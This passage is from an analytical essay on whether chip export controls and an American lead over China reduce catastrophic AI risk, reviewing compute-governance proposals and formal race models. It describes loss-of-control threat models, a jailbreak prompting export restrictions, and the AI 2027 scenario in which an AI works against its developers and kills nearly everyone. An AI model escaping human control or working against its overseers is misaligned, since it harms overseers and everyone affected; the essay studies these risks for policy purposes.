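The same user assumed that China cared little about catastrophic risks from AI. Another, ofer, asked for evidence and quoted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's 2019 principles, which call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and for research on the risks of superintelligence. aogara conceded the point about governments but argued more narrowly that OpenAI and DeepMind, then the leading developers, had invested seriously in safety, and that slowing Chinese companies helped them. That argument concerns two companies as they were in 2022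 and gives no reason to expect the same care from whoever leads later.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Everyone in that discussion assumed that a government can restrict AI by restricting chips, an idea known as compute governance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against chip export controls, traces the idea to researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. An influential 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, co-written by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, named compute as a key factor.

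A developer needs algorithms, data and compute to train a model. People can send algorithms and data abroad in seconds, but chips are physical objects, and few companies can make good ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how a government could use this difference. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

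Their scheme has three parts:

- **Detecting.** Large data centres are hard to hide, and satellite images would reveal undeclared ones.
- **Counting.** A seller would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips on site, helped by tamper-evident cameras, and would check that chips reported as broken really were.
- **Denying.** The government could refuse a licence. It could also require firmware, the software built into a chip, that makes the chip estimate its location from the delay of signals sent by known landmarks. The estimate would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to tell one country from another in most cases, and a chip in the wrong country could disable itself.

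Most of this was a proposal. The United States had licences, but it didn't know where every chip was.

Chip export controls are worthwhile only if compute largely determines what an AI system can do. Hendrycks and his co-authors report a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests, across models trained with roughly 10²² to 10²⁵ calculations. But developers who used more compute were usually also working later, with better algorithms and data, and a simple correlation can't separate the effects of the three. The correlation is good evidence that compute helps, but weaker evidence that a developer short of chips can't reach the frontier by other means.

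### Buying time for regulators

In October 2022, the month of the first chip rule, a US State Department bureau that works on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons invited bids for a study of AI risks. Gladstone AI, a four-person company, won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024). The company delivered its report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), in February 2024 after 13 months of work and conversations with more than 200 people. According to its cover, the report's views are not those of the State Department.

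The Gladstone report treats loss of control as one of two main dangers, alongside the use of AI as a weapon. It defines loss of control as a future system becoming so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. It argues that both dangers grow as more organisations acquire the technology.

The report's plan begins with export controls, among other "interim safeguards". The government, rather than the companies, would use the time gained to build up its own expertise and basic oversight. Congress would then create an agency to license advanced AI, and finally the rules would become international law. The report measures the time gained by a "breakout timeline", which is how long an organisation would need to train a system equal to the best in existence, starting from nothing. One example aims for 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time.

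Harris and his co-authors were mainly worried about competition among American companies, which chip controls on China do nothing to slow. So they also wanted Congress to ban training a model with more than a set amount of compute. Chip exporters might have to sell only chips that can report whether someone is using them in a large training run. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban.

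The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with much of the Gladstone Report's diagnosis but found its limits too strict. In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), he noted that its illustrative ban began at 10²⁵ calculations, about half the amount that outside estimates gave for GPT-4. A reply on behalf of the report said the numbers were examples, not recommendations. Mowshowitz also asked why China would join a scheme in which the United States and its allies control the chip supply. If China stayed out, he argued, strict limits at home would prevent the United States from getting far enough ahead to ignore China's wishes. Any limit on American training shortens the American lead, so a ban this strict needs either a very long lead or China's consent.

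According to TIME, the full report also raises two doubts about chip controls. Heavy-handed rules could strengthen foreign chip industries and so weaken American influence over the chip supply. And as algorithms improve, developers need less compute for the same ability, so chip controls can delay the spread of advanced AI but might eventually be unable to prevent it. The authors suggested that the new agency could consider blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might prove unworkable.

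### A lead as a margin for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that controlling AI systems much smarter than people is an unsolved problem. He thought people could solve it, but could easily fail during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and progress speeds up sharply.

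In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the leading country might have to slow down during the intelligence explosion, perhaps by waiting six months to check its systems or by giving a large share of its chips to safety research. A country with a two-month lead could do neither, because it would fear being overtaken, but a country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it. Amodei used the same two figures, two years and six months, in his ChinaTalk interview eight months later.

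Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead of only months could be enough to defeat any rival militarily. If so, a country two years ahead could spend far more than six months of its lead on caution. He doesn't say how much time it should spend, or who would make it do so.

He called the export controls "incredibly prescient", but he doubted that they would stop China from competing in AI. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, a generation or two behind the best, and Huawei's processors seemed only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. He argued that even much costlier manufacturing would hardly matter. Making an Nvidia chip, with its memory and packaging, costs less than 20% of its selling price, and chips are 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is therefore at most about 12% of a data centre's cost, and tripling it would raise the total by less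 than a quarter. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit on the largest training runs, and in the previous decade China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

This calculation assumes that China can make enough chips if it spends enough. Aschenbrenner said that how many it could make was a critical open question. He also noted that Chinese chips still relied on Western high-bandwidth memory, and was puzzled that exports of it were not controlled. The United States restricted those exports six months later, which makes his estimate less reliable.

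Theft worried him more. He thought that someone could explain the essential algorithms in a one-hour call, and that China could steal them, or the finished models, from American companies with poor security. In his account, chips produce only part of the lead, and theft could undo much of what the controls had gained. His most urgent demand was therefore for much tighter security at the laboratories.

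Aschenbrenner mainly wanted to keep the Chinese Communist Party from getting ahead, though he also feared that North Korea, Iran or terrorists would get hold of stolen systems. He thought an early treaty with China would fail because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He proposed waiting to make a deal until the United States was clearly going to win. Washington would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, and in return China would accept limits on the spread of AI and common safety rules. Under this plan, nearly all American leverage would come from the lead, and China would have to refrain from drastic action as it saw itself losing.

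*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes his whole account. It argues that telling governments they are in a struggle for national survival makes them behave that way, and so helps to create the race that Aschenbrenner says he is describing. Aschenbrenner would answer that Beijing will notice the power of AI on its own, as models improve and revenues grow. If he is right, staying quiet about that power gains little, but it is still an open question how loudly a government should announce that it means to win.

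### Chips as enriched uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a long lead would itself be dangerous. They argue that a country falling far behind would have reason to fear that its rival might lose control of a very powerful AI system, or might keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. They expect the weaker country to sabotage its rival's project rather than accept either risk, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

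If they are right, the buffer argument has a serious problem, because an American lead of two years might provoke an attack before anyone had spent even a month of it on safety. Aschenbrenner saw the same danger and hoped his deal would prevent it. They disagree about whether a losing country would rather bargain or attack.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, tracking them closely and keeping them from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain China, and are less clear about how far the United States should restrict China's chip supply. They reject the view that companies should sell chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries, and their example of smuggling is a shipment from Singapore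 to China. But if controls held China back too far, they would create the large gap in AI capability that the three expect a superpower to resist by force.

Their account of losing control is the most detailed in these texts, and it describes three routes. In the first, companies and armies gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can't function without it. In the second, one person releases a capable system with no safeguards. In the third, automated research runs faster than people can follow. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone pursues automated research at full speed with today's safeguards.

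Denying chips to terrorists mainly helps prevent one person from releasing a system. The other two routes to losing control start inside rich countries and large companies that have plenty of chips. For automated research, the paper proposes deterrence, in the expectation that rivalry will make governments reckless and that officials might accept a risk of disaster above 10% if the alternative were defeat. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million.

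### What officials said in public

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that strict and lasting controls could degrade the "battlefield capabilities" of America's adversaries (quoted in Steinfeld, 2025). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to deny the most advanced chips to foreign adversaries, according to CM Trade Law's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

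The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing in his newsletter Programmable Mutter in January 2025, described the AI Diffusion Framework in similar terms. Its drafters feared that China would use strong AI to undermine American security, and they wanted most other countries to keep buying American chips. Farrell quotes an unnamed official who told the *Financial Times* that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and that "every minute counts". The official spoke of protecting this lead, while safety advocates want it so that developers can slow down and give up part of it.

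The safety case may still have influenced policy out of public view. According to the Cairo Review essay, former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, drove the Biden administration's export controls from posts in the White House and the Commerce Department. The centre's major donors included Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose founder was also an early investor in Anthropic. This shows that people worried about AI catastrophe had access to officials, but not that fear of losing control determined policy. In 2022 Charles He, a commenter on Clare's post, thought it very unlikely that such concerns had even partly motivated the rule.

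The Commerce Department came closer to giving a safety reason in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, the apparent trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety limits. The concern was what foreign users might do with an American model, which is closer to misuse than to loss of control, and the restriction did not involve chips.

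### Who ends up with the power

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, who says he played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, argues against comparing AI chips with uranium. Bulk uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so a government would have to look into what everyone is doing with them to find the dangerous ones. He spent months searching for a technical way to identify only the risky uses and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

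He therefore fears that a worldwide system strict enough to stop dangerous AI would give whoever ran it enormous power while democracy is weakening in many countries. It could end in permanent authoritarian rule, which he thinks might be worse than extinction. He objects mainly to strict control over all the world's compute. He accepts some export controls and some checks on customers, and says the danger grows as the measures get stricter.

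The Diffusion Framework was the closest Washington came to such a system. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes it as designed to give Google, Microsoft and Amazon a significant advantage over foreign cloud companies. Farrell reports that American companies that wanted blanket permission to ship chips abroad would have had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warns that allies such as Poland and the Baltic states would feel bitterly slighted, and says that countries had seen American chip rules grow by most of a thousand pages in 30 months.

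The framework never took effect, so most of these harms did not occur. Controls aimed only at China also leave the number of American developers unchanged, which partly answers the complaint about companies. They do concentrate power in one state, because the United States decides who gets the chips. The November 2026 rule increases this concentration by favouring American companies in the five countries it added.

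Hendrycks and his co-authors dismiss the objection as part of a "hands-off" strategy that they consider not credible. But their paper contains a better reply, because they oppose a single government project to build superintelligence and want several powers to keep each other in check. People who argue for fewer developers can't use that reply as easily, because limiting the technology to fewer organisations lowers the chance of an accident but also gives those that remain more power.

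### The bet on compute

Farrell counted five bets behind the Diffusion Framework: that more compute makes better AI and this takes the most advanced chips, that human-level AI was close, that controls on physical goods can work, that the Bureau of Industry and Security had the staff and data to run them, and that the next president would keep the rules. The next president dropped them within four months.

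He thought DeepSeek had weakened the bet on compute, but Amodei's reply that DeepSeek's costs fitted the usual trend considerably weakens that example. Market prices also suggest that chips are still important. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in May that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier, although older chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. AI companies consistently named chip manufacturing capacity as the limit on their growth. But they need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. The prices show that compute is scarce and valuable, but not whether a developer with much less of it can still build a dangerous system.

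In January 2025, Farrell was "very confident" that no great leap in AI was near. The Firefox developers' results with Mythos Preview have since undermined that prediction. If dangerous systems are close, a lead of a year or two matters more than Farrell acknowledged.

But a short timetable is also a problem for the controls, because they may take too long to work. The Cairo Review essay argued in 2025 that China already had enough compute for at least two more generations of models, and reported that some supporters of the controls now expected to wait up to a decade for a clear American advantage. It also said that Schmidt, who had co-written the plan to treat chips like uranium, now basically admitted that the controls had sped up China's own technology.

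His other main point is that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military ties. That weakens the official case for the controls but barely affects the safety case, because a civilian company can also lose control of its system. The timing of dangerous AI matters more for safety. If it arrives very soon, Chinese developers may already have the chips to build it, and if it arrives in 15 years, Chinese factories may supply them, so the controls can do most for safety in the years between.

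## What race models and simulations say about leads and numbers of rivals

Company leaders and policy writers disagree about what developers will do when a rival is close behind, and there have been few races to build something that might escape its makers' control. Economists and political scientists have studied the question with mathematical models. The modeller writes down what each side wants and can do, then works out which choices follow. This is a good way to expose unstated assumptions that an argument depends on. It can't show whether those assumptions are true, and any percentages it produces depend on the numbers the modeller put in.

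### Adding up the chances of failure

The argument for having fewer developers starts from the chance that at least one of them loses control. If n developers each lose control with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For five developers with a 5% risk each, it is about 23%. A sixth developer with the same risk raises it only to about 26%, so stopping that developer removes less than four percentage points of risk.

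It matters much more which developer stops. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of losing control and a careless sixth has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one loses control is then about 38%. Stopping the careless developer lowers it to 23%, while stopping any of the others lowers it only to 35%. By this calculation, controls on China reduce the risk a lot if Chinese developers are the careless ones, and rather little if they are about as careful as everyone else.

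The total risk also depends on which programmes are counted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. If each of the 72 had a 5% chance of causing disaster, the formula would give a 97% chance of disaster overall. That figure is absurd, because a programme without the compute to train a dangerous system has a p close to zero. In this formula, chip controls lower the total risk by keeping p near zero for most of the 72.

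Developers probably don't fail independently. They train their models in similar ways, read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so a flaw in one company's method is probably present in the others'. In the extreme case where a single shared flaw causes every failure, either all the developers fail or none does, and the risk is 5% whether there are two of them or twenty. The more correlated their failures are, the less removing one developer reduces the risk.

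A fixed p also assumes that each developer makes one attempt, when developers build system after system. A control that delays a developer without stopping it therefore mostly moves the risk to a later year, which helps only if people learn something useful about safety in the meantime. Keeping p fixed also ignores how developers respond to each other, so the calculation can't account for the main worry about racing, which is that p rises when a rival is near.

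### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which the risk of disaster depends on the competition. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

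A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is small, a weak team can beat a strong one just by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

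If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival winning. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes its AI less safe by ε. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

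If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams take more care.

The most important case for the buffer argument is the one in which all teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose there are two teams, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard has to drop its own safety to just under s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s from the leader's success. It prefers to stay behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking a challenge, so, as in the paper's formula, it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

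At maximum enmity, the leader's safety level in the model equals its lead, and the laggard takes no precautions. This is the buffer argument in its purest form, but the leader uses its whole lead for safety only because it gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. A real company with a wide margin gets more customers, so the model's assumption favors the buffer argument.

Under the formula, controls could also backfire. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If controls raise the lead to 0.3 and nothing else changes, safety rises to 0.6. If they also raise enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33, lower than before the controls. The lead has to grow in the same proportion as enmity to keep safety at 0.4, which here means a lead of 0.36. Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory would be, so a government can raise it by announcing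 what it plans to do if it wins.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity but suggested varying it. If enmity varies, the leader can be no safer than the lowest limit set by any rival. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.6. The American rival limits the leader to a safety level of 0.4 and the Chinese rival limits it to 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.4. Holding the Chinese team back further would not change that choice unless the American rival's limit also rose.

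### When more teams are safer

Their formulas also give the risk for any number of teams. These are the chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In most of the table, adding teams increases the risk. When capabilities are public, this is because the second-best of five teams is usually closer to the leader than the second-best of two. Throughout the table, risk is lowest when teams don't know whether they are ahead, which surprised the three researchers. Such teams have little reason to risk cutting corners.

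The exception is in the middle row at µ = 5, where five teams are safer than two. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Jeffrey Ding quoted this finding in a footnote to his ChinAI reply to Anthropic to explain why he wasn't convinced that a large American lead is safer.

Ding quoted it accurately, but it supports his argument less than he needs. At an enmity of 0.5, the reversal begins at about µ = 3.8, where the chance of disaster has already fallen to about 5%. At maximum enmity, it begins when the chance of disaster is about 2.5%. The reversal appears at serious levels of risk only among teams that hardly mind losing to each other (about 26% at an enmity of 0.1), and few people would describe the United States and China that way. The finding is also about the number of teams, so it isn't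 evidence against a lead as such.

It isn't obvious which case applies to real developers. They release models that anyone can test, so rivals know roughly where they stand, but outsiders don't know what a company has not yet released.

### Laggards who gamble

A later model would have supported Ding's argument better. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead always makes the leader safer when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds conditions in which a longer lead has the opposite effect.

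In their race, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version carries the highest risk of a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits may learn how to deploy the technology safely, but its rival may win first. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which again represents enmity and is always less than 1.

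The outcome depends mostly on what the laggard chooses. In a simplified version, the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it gambles, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses. It does better by gambling when its enmity, e, is greater than d/(w + d). With a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster, it gambles at any enmity above 0.4. If its chance of winning falls to 10% and the chance of disaster stays the same, it gambles only above 0.67.

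A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and two states that are level tend to be patient, because each can hope to reach the safe version first. The danger comes from a state that is behind and very hostile to its rival, but still has a decent chance of winning with the AI it already has. In those conditions, the risk falls if the laggard catches up. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, a gap is safer than a tie.

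Chip controls may well produce a laggard of the dangerous kind. In the simplified version, a laggard whose enmity is 0.5 and whose chance of winning is 30% gambles. Controls that cut its chance to 10% would persuade it to stop, but if they also raise its enmity to 0.7, it gambles anyway, and with worse odds. In this model, controls that greatly reduce the laggard's chance of winning are safer than leaky ones, provided that they don't also raise its enmity too much. Stafford and colleagues thought that other countries might reduce the danger either by helping a laggard catch up or by helping the leader get too far ahead to catch, though they suspected that building trust between the rivals would often work better. In their model, more enmity increased the risk whenever it had any effect.

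They also found that safety research can backfire. If it makes the most powerful version of a technology somewhat less dangerous, states that would have held that version back may decide to use it, and the total risk goes up. In their model, more safety is certain to lower the total risk only once the technology is safe enough that the states would use it anyway. A developer that used its lead to make a dangerous system partly safe could therefore leave the world worse off if others then decided to deploy it.

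There is some evidence that people behave like the laggard in the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simple race game chose the option labelled "Unsafe" more often when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. People in a laboratory game are a poor guide to how governments or boards of directors would act, since those have advisers, procedures and much more to lose. But the result is in the direction that Stafford and colleagues predicted, and it counts against the idea that whoever is behind will simply accept it.

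### Luck and the loser's precautions

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so a state with a better score is only more likely to win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. At zero decisiveness, the states are equally likely to win. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, its value in the older model, which is therefore a special case of the newer one.

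Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small advantage is enough to win. Competitors then have a strong reason to cut corners, and they have little reason to do so when it barely changes their odds. The atomic bomb is a historical example. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and caution gave way to speed. AI development may have gone through a similar change. The race becomes more decisive as companies get better at predicting what an extra $1 billion of compute will buy them, and that predictability also makes chips worth controlling.

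The effect of secrecy also depends on how much luck matters in the race. When luck matters little and the rivals are bitter, publishing everyone's capability is dangerous, because rivals who discover they are close cut corners. When luck matters more, publishing is safer than secrecy, because states that find themselves far behind stop trying.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' most relevant extension for loss of control drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since an AI system that escapes from the company in second place is just as much a disaster. They let the loser's precautions count for up to half of the total and found that both sides then take less care, because caution slows the side that takes it and gives that side only part of the benefit. When enmity is at its maximum and neither side knows its own capability, each takes half the precautions it would take if only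 the winner's counted. This supports the argument for fewer developers, since every extra developer whose mistakes can hurt everyone also weakens the others' reasons to be careful.

They also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and assume that democracies mind more than autocracies. A democracy racing an autocracy then takes less care than it would against another democracy. If that assumption is right, a careless Chinese rival makes American developers more careless too, and the gain from removing it is larger than the simple sum suggests. The model does not test whether the assumption fits AI.

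### Rivals in the same country

Controls on China leave American companies racing each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models such a race. Three companies compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe, which includes losing control of AI. Each company decides how much of its compute to put into making its models more capable. Gan took several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which companies at full speed take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way.

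If the three companies had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. They race because each gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger it adds. Each company races harder when there are more of them. Gan also tried a version in which every added company brings its own danger. In that version, each company may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in the cases he computed.

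This model includes no Chinese developer, yet its three companies still race at full speed. Making every company put a quarter of its compute into safety, five times the usual share, without limiting speed lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, and most of the benefit is lost. For the buffer argument, this means that a lead over China is of little use until a common rule binds the American companies, a condition that Amodei accepted in principle in 2025.

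Gan describes two other models from 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh studied two companies that could in principle hold each other to a safe pace, and found that hidden capabilities make this harder. That is in tension with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance was beneficial. Both can be right, because secrecy keeps a company from seeing that a rival is close and being tempted to undercut it, but also from checking that the rival is keeping to a slower pace.

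### What a pause costs when the follower learns from the leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, replaces the rival companies with a leading country and a following one. The follower does its own research and also closes a fixed share of the gap each month by picking up what the leader has discovered. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer.

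A leader can therefore pause for longer than the length of its lead before the follower catches up. In Gan's main case the follower is six months behind, but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader paused. Gan took both figures as inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and calculated that for both to be true, about four fifths of the follower's progress must come from the leader. If Chinese developers learn much less than that from American ones, a US developer with a six-month lead could pause for little more than six months before being caught.

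Gan then estimated how much the pause reduces the chance of catastrophe. That chance is 80% if both countries go at full speed and 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research. He also tested measures that slow the follower. The middle two rows represent restrictions on hardware, and the last represents better protection of research secrets.

| Change to the follower | Months needed to catch a halted leader | Longest pause that keeps the lead, in months | Chance of catastrophe after that pause |
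|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12.0 | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 | 13.4 | 24% |
| Its own research a quarter slower | 13.5 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Learning from the leader halved | 14.9 | 15.2 | 18% |

Quite severe hardware limits gain about six weeks and lower the risk by five points. Halving what the follower learns from the leader gains about twice as much time. This supports Aschenbrenner's complaint that theft could undo the controls, but the ranking follows from the assumption that the follower is mostly copying. By Gan's formulas, if the follower is eight months behind instead of six and still needs 12 months to catch up, a 10% cut in its own research gains about 0.8 months and a 10% cut in copying only about 0.4. With a four-month lead, the research cut gains about 0.4 months and the copying cut about 0.8. So chip controls do more for a country that already has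 a long lead than for one whose rival is close behind.

All of these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes, for instance because the winner uses its AI to stop dangerous projects elsewhere. Gan calls this a "substantive termination assumption". If the follower carries on and can still lose control of its own system, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. That chance falls to 62% if the follower makes as much progress on safety as the leader, and to 47% if the follower keeps its own slower safety work but adopts half of what the leader learns. Defenders of the buffer argument rarely say what happens in China after the careful American developer has succeeded, though in this model that matters far more than an extra month or two of lead.

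Gan's paper is mainly about agreements, and it gives the bargaining argument some support. If both countries pause for two years, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7%, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. A leader pausing alone could not wait that long without being overtaken. The pact holds because each side has time to react if the other cheats. A follower with as much compute as the leader, though still six months behind, could secretly catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A gap in chips therefore makes cheating easier to deter, but it also makes the pact less attractive to the weaker side. When Gan assumes that the follower expects a smaller share of power if both race, the pact stops being worthwhile for the follower after about 11 months, compared with 19 in his main case. He admits that the values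 he gives to survival and power are not based on evidence.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Much of the case for staying ahead assumes that neither country would hold back even if the other did. Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute this in *The Manhattan Trap*. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every mental task. The first is that the first country to have it could overwhelm all others militarily. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if both hold, racing is a mistake.

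An AI able to defeat every army would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. To stay ahead of rivals, it would also have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it, and racing would take resources from that work. Other nuclear powers would have reason to attack the project before it finished. Even if the project succeeded, whoever ran the system would have so much power at home that democracy might not survive.

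They especially criticize the idea of a safety buffer. On their assumptions, China would leave an American project alone only if it didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the project had got, or believed that it could still win. The first contradicts the reason for racing, and they think the second very unlikely. The third means a close race, in which there is no buffer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage for similar reasons.

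They argue formally that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only out of fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too. If holding back together were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than 50%. The low threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the payoff of 10, which is an assumption.

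Gan assumes the opposite, a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that breaks away while its rival does not gets 3.2 and a country that cooperates gets 2.5. He sets the chance of catastrophe at 20% when only one country races. If that chance were above 34% and everything else in his example stayed the same, breaking away would be worth less than cooperating, and his game would become theirs. The disagreement is about how dangerous governments think it would be to build the AI alone. Amodei made a similar point in 2025 when he told people who wanted a pause to produce compelling evidence of danger first.

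Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational, and it is a fair argument for chip controls. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back leaves a 20% chance that China builds it, which it considers just as bad. It will then choose to build. If controls cut the 20% to 5%, it would do better to wait. This is perhaps the clearest safety argument for controls, but it requires Washington to wait. Katzke and Futerman favour verified agreements over unilateral advantage, but they are arguing against a crash programme to build superintelligence, and they say that a country can seek a general technological edge without one. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

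### Games with human players and written futures

Role-playing games can include some of the confusion, pride and domestic politics that equations leave out. The best-known one on this subject is Intelligence Rising, in which teams act as governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide how their moves turn out. A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played over four years. Katzke and Futerman cite the paper because countries in second place in the games regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The explanation offered was that, without an earlier treaty protecting other states' independence, anyone not allied with the winner could see its AI as a threat to their existence.

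That matches Stafford and colleagues' frustrated laggard, and it is a warning about long leads. But the facilitators were reporting patterns they noticed, and nobody ran the same game many times with a short lead and then a long one. The designers also had to decide in advance how powerful AI would become and how quickly, so the players were reacting to the designers' assumptions. And it is easier to attack China in a game than in reality.

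The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, has been more widely read than any of the models. It follows an imaginary American company whose AI does more and more of its own research, until staff find signs that the latest system is working against them. A Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one of the two endings, the committee in charge decides that stopping is too risky with China so close, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee switches to older, more transparent systems, and people keep control.

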